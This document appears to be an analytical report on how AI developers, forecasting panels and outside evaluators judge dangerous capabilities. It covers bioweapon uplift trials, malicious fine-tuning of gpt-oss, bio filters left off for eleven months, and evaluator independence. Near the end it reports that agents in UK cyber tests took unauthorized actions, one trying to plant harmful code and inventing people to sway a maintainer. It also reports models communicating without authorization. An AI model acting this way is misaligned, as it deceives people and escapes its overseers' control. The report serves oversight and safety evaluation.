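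One of the tests was an uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with a model's help. Anthropic recruited participants through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans.

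| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic's analysis suggested that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Both models' ratios were below 2.8, and all the participants made critical errors. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that only Sonnet 4 was clearly below the threshold. It thought Opus 4's result was too close to rule out that the model had crossed it.

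The size of the trial supports that caution. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6. The trial could not reliably distinguish 2.53 from 2.8. Anthropic had also set an upper line, a ratio of 5, above which it expected significant additional risk. But the control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. (Anthropic had an alternative upper line based on raw scores.)

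Other tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out that the model had crossed the danger threshold, and a score above 80% as evidence that it had. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 Anthropic had set as the threshold for that test. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model over three days. They thought it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but made errors that would still have stopped many attackers.

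No single result settled whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic had to use judgment. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had not determined whether the model needed the new safeguards, and that it might remove them if it later found that the model was below the threshold.

Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, but the participants had used an earlier version that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned further analysis but did not expect it to change this conclusion.

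### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI's High threshold in biology applies to a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as High on the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of the threshold. Several recent improvements that might each look minor could together carry a model across it, so a developer that compares each model only with the one before could pass a threshold without seeing a large jump.

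Outside testing did not clearly show that the model had crossed the threshold. Eight members of SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version that would answer harmful questions. They found that it did better than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on tasks where finding and combining sources helped a lot, and about as well on tasks where this helped little. It correctly answered four of ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5.

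SecureBio also had a problem that internal testers could have investigated more easily. During two of its tests, the agent apparently changed and began answering after a single short step of reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's. An outsider who tests a product through the ordinary interface may measure such a fault instead of the model's ability.

OpenAI also surveyed seven biosecurity experts after each had used the agent for three to five hours. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment. Some of its mistakes could set even semi-experienced users back by months. Since the threshold concerns novices, OpenAI could have cited these findings as a reason to answer "no".

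Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that releasing the system without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company could not be sure it was dangerous. OpenAI later took the same approach to its GPT-5 thinking model.

### Why a company might choose caution

These decisions burdened the companies. Anthropic's new filters used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate requests, and the company added more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. It could have avoided much of this by arguing that 2.53 was below 2.8.

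But neither decision stopped a release, because both companies had safeguards ready. It would be harder for a company to be honest about its uncertainty if a model were ready to sell before its safeguards were ready.

In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a very broad filter on biological topics, then spent several weeks narrowing it. Anthropic said that waiting for a better filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The broad filter allowed an earlier release but made the model less useful to people with harmless biological questions. Caution can also shorten testing, because a company that assumes its model has crossed a threshold does not have to finish the slow work of establishing whether it has.

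Reputation is another possible motive. NTI's *Risky Business*, a commentary from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent a "significant step" and praised its precautionary approach. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique by the creator of the website AI Safety Claims Analysis, objected that OpenAI had not said whether it had put in place the security controls required for a High model. It added that the requirements were too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that OpenAI had met them.

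A precautionary decision also reveals little about how likely the company thought a crossing was. Suppose effective safeguards cost $1 million, and releasing a model without them would cause an expected loss of $20 million if the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards are worth buying whenever the chance of a crossing exceeds 5%, so a company that thinks the chance is 6% and one that thinks it is 90% will both buy them. The decisions of 2025 are therefore good evidence that the companies would act before they were certain, but weak evidence that they estimated the danger accurately.

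### OpenAI's misuse training of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about gpt-oss-120b, finding that it was not High. The model has open weights, so anyone can download it, run it and train it further. OpenAI cannot withdraw downloaded copies or make users keep its filters. Releasing the model would have been much harder to justify if OpenAI had rated it High, so the company had a stronger reason to conclude that it was not.

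Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that an attacker could do with gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They used a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests and trained it to do as well as possible in biology, with web browsing and data from human experts. They trained another version on hacking challenges. Both versions remained less capable than o3, which was below OpenAI's High threshold, and the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached that threshold.

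OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that these experiments required infrastructure and expertise that are rare outside the major AI companies. It therefore asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers read a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and they had an hour to question the researchers.

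OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered urgent. METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counted 9 of these as adopted, while METR (2025) counted 8:

| Type of recommendation | Urgent: adopted / made | All: adopted / made |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out more of the model's abilities | 4 / 4 | 5 / 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 / 1 | 2 / 6 |
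| Safeguards | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Other information | 0 / 1 | 1 / 3 |
| Total | 5 / 6 | 8 / 17 |

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. The test mattered because o3 had already beaten experts on OpenAI's other three biology tests. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again, which made them look less capable. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on material that more closely resembled the test, which could make that model look more capable. The review could therefore have moved the estimate up or down.

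The urgent recommendation that OpenAI did not fully adopt was to publish clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI first replied that it used "a holistic process". When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them or explain how it chose them. METR could therefore help OpenAI measure the model better, but could not check whether OpenAI had correctly judged the result to be above or below the threshold.

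OpenAI asked METR only for recommendations that the company could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR's discussion of the missing criteria had compared the final paper with a confidential draft, and OpenAI asked METR to remove that comparison. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

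OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss would add little to the danger from models that anyone could already download. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which came out during the work. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model scored about as well as gpt-oss or better.

This argument is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's warning in July, when it released ChatGPT agent, that small increases in capability can add up until a model crosses the threshold. By August, the company was treating the small size of an increase as reassuring. If every developer reasons this way, each release can look harmless while open models as a group become much more dangerous.

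### Eleven months without filters

A developer can estimate a model's abilities correctly and still misjudge the risk, because the risk also depends on whether the safeguards work. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its biological safeguards had been off for eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026).

Anthropic uses AI filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, which handled around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned the filters off. It had also turned off the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review and might have revealed the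 failure.

Outside vendors recruited and vetted the contractors, and many could not have screened out even relatively unskilled attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

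This search was reassuring but incomplete. Even if none of 30 randomly chosen conversations is concerning, up to 34 of the 378 could be, at 95% confidence. Any conversations from a malicious red-teamer would have been in the group that staff only sampled. Sonnet 5 may also have missed some dangerous conversations. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But it now considered other undiscovered failures of this kind more likely.

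The company also corrected its February 2026 risk report, which had not considered the contractor platforms. It raised its assessment of what the biological risk had been in February from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the technology blog rud.is, called this a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

The original error favoured Anthropic, but nothing in the account suggests that it was deliberate. Anthropic had more access than any outsider and still did not know that its filters were off. In April 2026, a tip from an outsider led Anthropic to discover a second failure, in which a few contractors had obtained unauthorised access to its models, including about two weeks' access to Mythos Preview without biological filters. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

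### Thresholds and models in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI was relying on test results as well as precaution. It said that the results for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model with additional training in biology, "met our threshold for High capability" but fell below Critical. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's general models, scored higher on three of SecureBio's four tests of biological knowledge than any model SecureBio had tested before.

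Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological weapons used to apply to models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. The Next Web reports that it now applies to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said in August that its models might give such attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that statement would have come close to declaring that the models had crossed the threshold.

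Mowshowitz considers scarce expertise a reasonable main concern but worries that the new wording ignores other ways a model could help. He also expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat a model as having crossed if it seems dangerous but technically has not. If he is right, outsiders can learn more from what a company does with a model than from whether it says the model crossed a threshold.

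The August report also contained some numbers, which are rare in these documents. They concern the chance that a well-resourced group, such as a state programme, develops a new biological weapon much worse than COVID-19 and that someone then uses it. Mowshowitz quotes a range for each step, and the last row multiplies them:

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A particular group tries | 1% | 10% |
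| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Deliberate or accidental use within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| All three | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |

The overall estimates Mowshowitz quotes range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Each end of that range is ten times the corresponding estimate for a single group, which would be consistent with there being about ten such groups.

Mowshowitz thinks the figures are too low given the history of state weapons programmes and laboratory accidents, and that a state would be more likely to try if it expected to succeed. An AI model that made success easier could therefore raise both of the first two numbers. The range is wide, but critics can identify which step they dispute.

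Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological cases among the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO (2026), a US radio station, reported that one involved a request for help making a virus more harmful. Such cases confirm that people try to misuse the models, but a blocked attempt does not show whether the model could have made it succeed.

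### Employees as assessors

Internal teams can do work that most outsiders cannot. One trained gpt-oss for misuse, and Anthropic's stress-testing team reviewed a sabotage report from inside the company. But the company employs these teams and can overrule them. Their access also does not guarantee that their warnings reach the people who decide. The US congressman Greg Casar noted in a letter to Anthropic that an OpenAI team had seen models communicating without authorisation in late May 2026, but that nobody had escalated this as significant.

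Anthropic has some protections against managers who ignore or hide bad news. In its 2025 policy, it promised a way for staff to report possible violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also circulates unredacted risk reports among staff, so they can notice if the public version is misleading. Neither protection lets staff change the company's estimate.

The August 2026 report gave outsiders an unusual view of disagreement within Anthropic. The company gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check whether the draft misrepresented or omitted what the company knew. According to The Next Web, the model's review described the decision to raise the misalignment risk to "low" as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

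The review also criticised one section as too reassuring and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not delay the report to address them more fully. Mythos 5 had broad access but little independence, because Anthropic built it and the report assessed the risks from Anthropic's models. The review itself pointed out this conflict of interest.

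Some employees have made their disagreement public. WDBO reported in September 2026 that an Anthropic researcher had resigned over concerns that the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) identified the researcher as Jacob Coxon and reported Coxon's warning that AI could cause human extinction. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk.

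By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

Robinson's criticism is worth taking seriously because Robinson's job involved preparing the documents OpenAI uses to present its safety case to the public. But general criticism of a company's culture does not show that a particular estimate was wrong, and people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of the staff.

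Resignations can also bias the average estimate among those who remain. Suppose five employees put the chance that a model crosses the threshold at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, an average of about 15%. If the most worried employee leaves, the average falls to about 9%, although nobody has learned anything new about the model.

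## Expert panels that forecast AI capabilities

Panels of outside forecasters have often expected AI capabilities to arrive much later than they did, and some of the people who underestimated them were already very worried about AI. A panel has no model to release, so it should be free of the developer's motivational bias. This record suggests that motivational bias may not be the main source of error, and that removing it may not be enough to make panels better than developers at judging dangerous capabilities.

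Much of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which usually compares experts in a subject with superforecasters, people who have forecast world events with unusual accuracy. Many earned the label by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

### A capability that arrived years early

In the winter of 2024–25, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. It asked them for the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert answered 0.3%, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

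The institute also asked how this figure would change if AI models reached various levels of ability. In one scenario, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about what went wrong in laboratory experiments with viruses. The median expert thought the risk would then be 1.5%.

Most participants expected this to happen only after 2030. By April 2025, the institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 could already do it. The model already existed when the survey closed, though OpenAI had only announced it and not yet released it, so most of the panel's forecasts were more than five years too late.

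The two risk figures imply that the panel thought the capability unlikely to arrive soon. The scenario assumed that a model passed the test in early 2026. If a forecaster puts the risk at 1.5% in that scenario and 0.3% overall, the scenario can have at most a 20% chance (0.3 ÷ 1.5), because a higher chance would by itself push the overall risk above 0.3%. This is only a rough guide, since the two medians may come from different people. Anyone who accepted the experts' reasoning and knew about o3 should have used 1.5%. Critics would have suspected a commercial motive if a developer had published a figure five times too low, but this panel had no product to protect.

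The experts also judged how much safeguards would help. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Testing a model cannot provide this kind of judgment, but the judgment is hard to check.

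### Overestimating the help that novices get

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about what novices could do in a laboratory. In 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and removed biological safeguards from some of the models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compared the results with forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the share of novices who completed all three tasks.

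| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the groups were about equal in size, the actual results were five successes without AI and four with it. A result of four in 77 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%, so even the superforecasters' 16% was probably too high. The virologists knew the most about laboratory work and made the worst forecasts, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference could be due to chance.

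The trial makes o3's test score less alarming, because a model can match virologists on written questions without making a novice competent in a laboratory. The first panel may therefore have expected the score to come later than it did and overestimated how much it would matter.

Parry and colleagues' respondents also put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. By the time they answered, o3 had met the condition that the earlier experts said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The respondents were a different group, and their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised their answer slightly. How much experts say future evidence would worry them may be a poor guide to how worried forecasters will be when that evidence arrives.

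### The tournament of 2022

Forecasters had already underestimated AI in 2022, when the institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025, the institute scored the 38 questions that had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

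| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these were yes-or-no forecasts, the Brier scores would be 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. But all four outcomes resulted from the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

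Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated some technologies. For example, they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually captured. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but neither individual forecasters nor the median beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

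Accurate short-term forecasters disagreed about long-term dangers at least as much as inaccurate ones did. Across forecasters, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. A developer or regulator could therefore choose a panel for its short-term forecasting record and still not know whose view of catastrophic risk to trust.

### Predicting OpenAI's own ratings

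The AI Digest's survey *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) asked outsiders to predict whether a developer would raise its own danger ratings. It collected answers from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later helped analyse the results. The respondents were not typical of the public. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

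OpenAI's framework at the time rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in several areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium in 2025, and a 65% chance of the same for autonomy. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the median chance of a rise from medium to high was 30%. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, but this covers only three questions. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

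Epoch AI thinks respondents mainly underestimated how much models could help non-experts make such weapons. But OpenAI's first High rating in biology was a precaution, and Active Site found no significant benefit to novices from the models of summer 2025. So the respondents may have judged the models fairly well but failed to foresee how cautious OpenAI would be.

Their forecasts were much more accurate on several tests of AI ability. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which measures AI research skills, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They overestimated progress on one coding test but underestimated it on Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, where they forecast 62% and the best model scored 82%.

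### Outsiders expected less acceleration

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey, run with the institute, on the acceleration of AI progress. Eight AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

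Nobody can score that forecast yet, and doubling the pace at one company would not be enough to fulfill it. But by late 2026, outside researchers were finding that they had underestimated the acceleration at Anthropic.

One of them was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In a survey that Anthropic reported in April 2026, its staff said that its Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt's best guess was that AI helped as much as having the staff work 1.55 times as fast would.

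Greenblatt's calculation resembled Cotra's but used the power 0.55 instead of a square root. If the staff work 1.55 times as fast, algorithmic progress is 1.55^0.55, or about 1.27, times as fast. Greenblatt attributed two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be (2/3 × 1.27) + 1/3, or about 1.18, times as fast. To double the overall pace, the staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

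Anthropic, by contrast, had written that doubling the rate of progress would require about a 40-fold uplift, roughly ten times what it observed. In informal polls, employees reported a 12-fold speed-up at a time when METR estimated that progress had about doubled. That fits Greenblatt's figure of 5.3 somewhat better than Anthropic's 40. Greenblatt seems to have had the better formula but underestimated how much AI was about to help. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

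In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the acceleration "very unexpected". Some of them had also written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development. They calculated that METR's estimate put the real world five months ahead of that scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress of any of them, had previously given a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. All of them now thought this would probably happen in 2027. Cotra also wrote that the result pointed to much faster progress than most outside researchers had projected.

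These outside researchers had no commercial reason to play down the acceleration, and several had spent years warning about it. Anthropic did have a commercial stake, yet its private central estimate in August, just below 2, was closer to METR's figure than theirs were. However, METR relied on Anthropic's data, and METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which included other developers' models, is not far above Greenblatt's range. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the finding applies to more complex real-world work, so the outsiders may have been less wrong about such work.

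Outsiders have sometimes expected AI to improve faster than it did. In August 2025, Greenblatt found in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that AI was improving more slowly than in a fast scenario that had seemed reasonably plausible. Some also recognised the acceleration early. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR argued that AI was plausibly more than doubling the output of Anthropic's researchers, though Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed.

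### Why outsiders can err in the same direction as developers

A developer may have a motive to understate what its model can do. Outsiders usually lack that motive, but they rely on older information, which also leads to low estimates when capabilities are rising. Suppose a capability doubles every four months. A panel that relies on four-month-old results and makes no allowance for growth will estimate half the true level. A developer that knows the true level and understates it by 20% will be closer. If the capability doubles every two months, the panel will estimate only a quarter of the true level.

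The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since 2025, and one survey shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated. In the survey, which opened on April 20, 2026, the panel predicted the length of software task that the best model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The forecasts could still have proved right, but most of the progress that experts expected over eight months had appeared in less than three weeks.

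Forecasters can account for steady growth by extending the trend, but this fails when the trend changes, as it does when AI starts to speed up AI research. Outsiders who carefully extended the trend in public models could still miss the acceleration at Anthropic, which was much clearer in unreleased models.

Mowshowitz thinks they should have seen it anyway. Employees of the leading companies had been saying that progress was very fast, and six weeks before METR's report Anthropic had publicly estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. If that is right, part of the problem was that outsiders did not believe the companies.

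The forecasters had some reason to doubt developers. When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that heavy users of its model thought it doubled their productivity, Hjalmar Wijk of METR suspected that the figures were inflated, as the LessWrong user wunan recounts. METR had earlier found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. Many of those who underestimated Cybench scores, however, expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on hacking tests for fear of scrutiny. Expecting companies to exaggerate and expecting them to stay quiet both led people to forecast less progress. An outsider can therefore add error by correcting too much for a developer's bias.

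### What could make panels more accurate

New evidence seems to narrow disagreement among forecasters more than argument does. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament hardly changed either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. After the Active Site trial, Parry and colleagues showed forecasters the results and one another's predictions. Among the 65 who answered again, estimates of the outbreak risk ended up much closer together; 26 forecasters lowered their estimate, 9 raised theirs and 30 left theirs unchanged.

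METR's pilot suggests that the right test could bring forecasts closer together. Experts gave a 20% chance and superforecasters 8%, but these became 20.5% and 18% when they imagined that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would have given them little new information, since many already expected such scores by 2027. A developer could use this kind of result to decide which tests to run for a panel. However, forecasters who agree after seeing the same evidence can still all be wrong.

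More recent data would help, though perhaps only modestly. AI Digest's respondents also forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date. Epoch AI calculates that $6.4 billion would have been more accurate. Tripling that figure, at the high end of the growth rates many respondents used, would have produced a forecast of $19.2 billion. This would have closed only about a fifth of the gap, because respondents also underestimated growth.

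Forecasts over shorter periods leave less time for a trend to change. AI Digest's one-year forecasts of test scores were mostly more accurate than the tournament's forecasts from 2022, though this may be partly because its respondents followed AI more closely than many of the tournament's participants. Repeating a survey also lets forecasters correct their earlier estimates. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters on the institute's continuing panel raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040.

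The institute's first biological study asked specialists in biology when AI would reach a certain level, which is mainly a question about AI. It might be better to ask people who study AI when a capability will arrive, and biologists how dangerous it would be. But the virologists forecast the laboratory trial poorly, which is a reason to check experts' judgments even within their own field. Superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did in the 2022 tournament, but in spring 2026 their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'.

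Panels also need carefully worded questions. After criticism, the Forecasting Research Institute revised a report from its continuing panel because of a problem with a question that asked members to predict the panel's later conclusions. People's forecasts of what others will think can differ from their own beliefs about the facts.

Even a well-chosen panel asked good questions cannot see the results of unreleased models unless the developer provides them. A developer that briefs a panel can correct the panel's outdated information, but can also influence its estimate by choosing what to leave out.

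## The terms on which outside evaluators work

Developers also influence the organisations that directly test their models. An honest evaluator can still reach a misleading conclusion if the developer lets it test only some models or withholds the most worrying evidence. An evaluator's independence depends mainly on five terms: who chooses it, who pays it, what it may see, who can redact or block its report, and whether anyone must respond to its findings.

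Outsiders do a minority of the testing that developers cite. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, likewise says that its members' internal teams assess both the models' capabilities and the safeguards, and that outsiders "complement and support" this work where appropriate.

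### Who chooses the evaluators

The developer usually sets the terms on which outside evaluators work. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and METR worked in partnership with the developer on 12 of them. The other three concerned Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which METR could run without anyone's permission because their weights were open. Evaluators can also test a closed model once it is on sale, but by then the developer has already decided to release it.

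A government institute may need a developer's permission to test its models, even though it doesn't need the developer's money. The AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, tests models before release only with developers' agreement. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2025 it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, as well as internal security information. The researchers' findings influenced changes to Anthropic's defences.

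A year later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. This had never happened before with an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Ticong noted that the institute had recently reported unauthorised actions by AI agents during its cyber tests. There were 19 in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the actions involved the earlier model Mythos 5. One agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to win over the maintainer. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations. These facts alone could suggest that Anthropic shut out an evaluator that had embarrassed it.

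About two weeks later, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) offered another explanation. It relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A US official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first. It remains unclear what changed, because Ticong had pointed out that the institute could test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted that model to US organisations too.

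Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on September 22. But METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5, done in partnership with Anthropic, is dated the same day, so Anthropic was still willing to work with at least one outside evaluator.

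A state evaluator that is independent of developers can still lose access to their models because another government objects. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that the Trump administration had reversed its restriction on Britain's testing of AI models. The restriction seems to have lasted only about a month, but it may have prevented the institute from testing four models before release, when developers can most easily change their safeguards. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

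### Who pays them

METR is funded by donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies as well. However, the companies give it a lot of free access to their models, which it needs for both research and evaluations. A developer could therefore make METR's work harder by ending that access, even though METR's income would not fall.

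Other evaluators are less separate from developers. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers fund some of the organisations that help evaluate them, and that a small number of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provide much of the money. Even evaluators that take no money from developers may share the same assumptions if they rely on the same funders. Averaging their estimates would then remove less error than it seems to.

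The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, published an open letter in September 2026 about the conditions evaluators should have when they work inside AI companies. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would forbid any payment that depends on the findings. It would also exclude evaluators that a frontier company owns or governs, or that do other significant business with one.

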